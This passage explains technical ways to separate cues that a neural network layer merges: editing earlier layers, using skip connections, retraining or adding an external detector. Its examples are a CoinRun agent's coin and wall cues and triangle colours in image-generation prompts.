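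When the researchers removed the colour from half of the red-triangle prompts, the models in three of five runs still couldn't draw blue triangles from ordinary prompts after 2,000 steps. Using a more extreme blue in the prompt worked in all five runs after about 1,000 steps. So the models could still draw a blue triangle, although they had started to associate "triangle" with red. But half of the red-triangle prompts still named the colour, so this doesn't show whether a more extreme blue would work if none of those prompts had named it.

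### Ways around a merged layer, and what they cost

If an earlier layer represents the cues separately, an edit there can remove one cue and keep the other, which no edit at the merged layer can do. Suppose an early layer encodes the coin as (1, 0) and the wall as (0, 1), and a later layer adds the two coordinates into a single number. That number is 2 when both cues are present and 1 when either is alone. If we set the second coordinate to zero in the early layer, the later number becomes 1 for a coin alone, 0 for a wall alone and 1 for both, so it depends only on the coin.

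The edit also removes the wall signal from every other part of the network that uses it, such as the part that makes the agent jump at the right time. Ordinary images then produce 1 instead of 2, so later layers may respond too weakly unless someone rescales the result. To find a layer that separates the cues, the researcher needs inputs that show one cue without the other. If even the first layer merges them, the researcher can only edit the input itself, for instance by painting the wall out of each image.

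Skip connections may preserve the difference between cues even when the layer they bypass merges them. Suppose the activations entering a layer are (1, 0) for a coin and (0, 1) for a wall, and the layer's output is (3, 3) for both. The skip connection adds the input back, giving (4, 3) and (3, 4). These are as far apart as the original activations, so an edit after the addition can still separate the cues. But later layers may have learned to ignore this difference, in which case they would need retraining to use it.

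No internal edit can give a layer a distinction it lacks, but further training on examples where the cues appear separately can. These examples have to make up enough of the training data, and the task has to depend on the difference. Okawa and colleagues found that combinations involving rarer concepts took considerably more training steps to learn. They also tried to repair models by fine-tuning, but this was generally not enough to teach new capabilities. Their models were small and their pictures artificial, so large pretrained models may be easier to repair, particularly if they learned to separate the cues before narrower training tied them together.

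A researcher can also add a separate detector that receives the input directly, such as the decision-maker that Trinh and colleagues trained on CoinRun images. Such a detector provides the outside information that the argument excludes, but the researcher has to train it on images that show the cues apart and run it alongside the original network.
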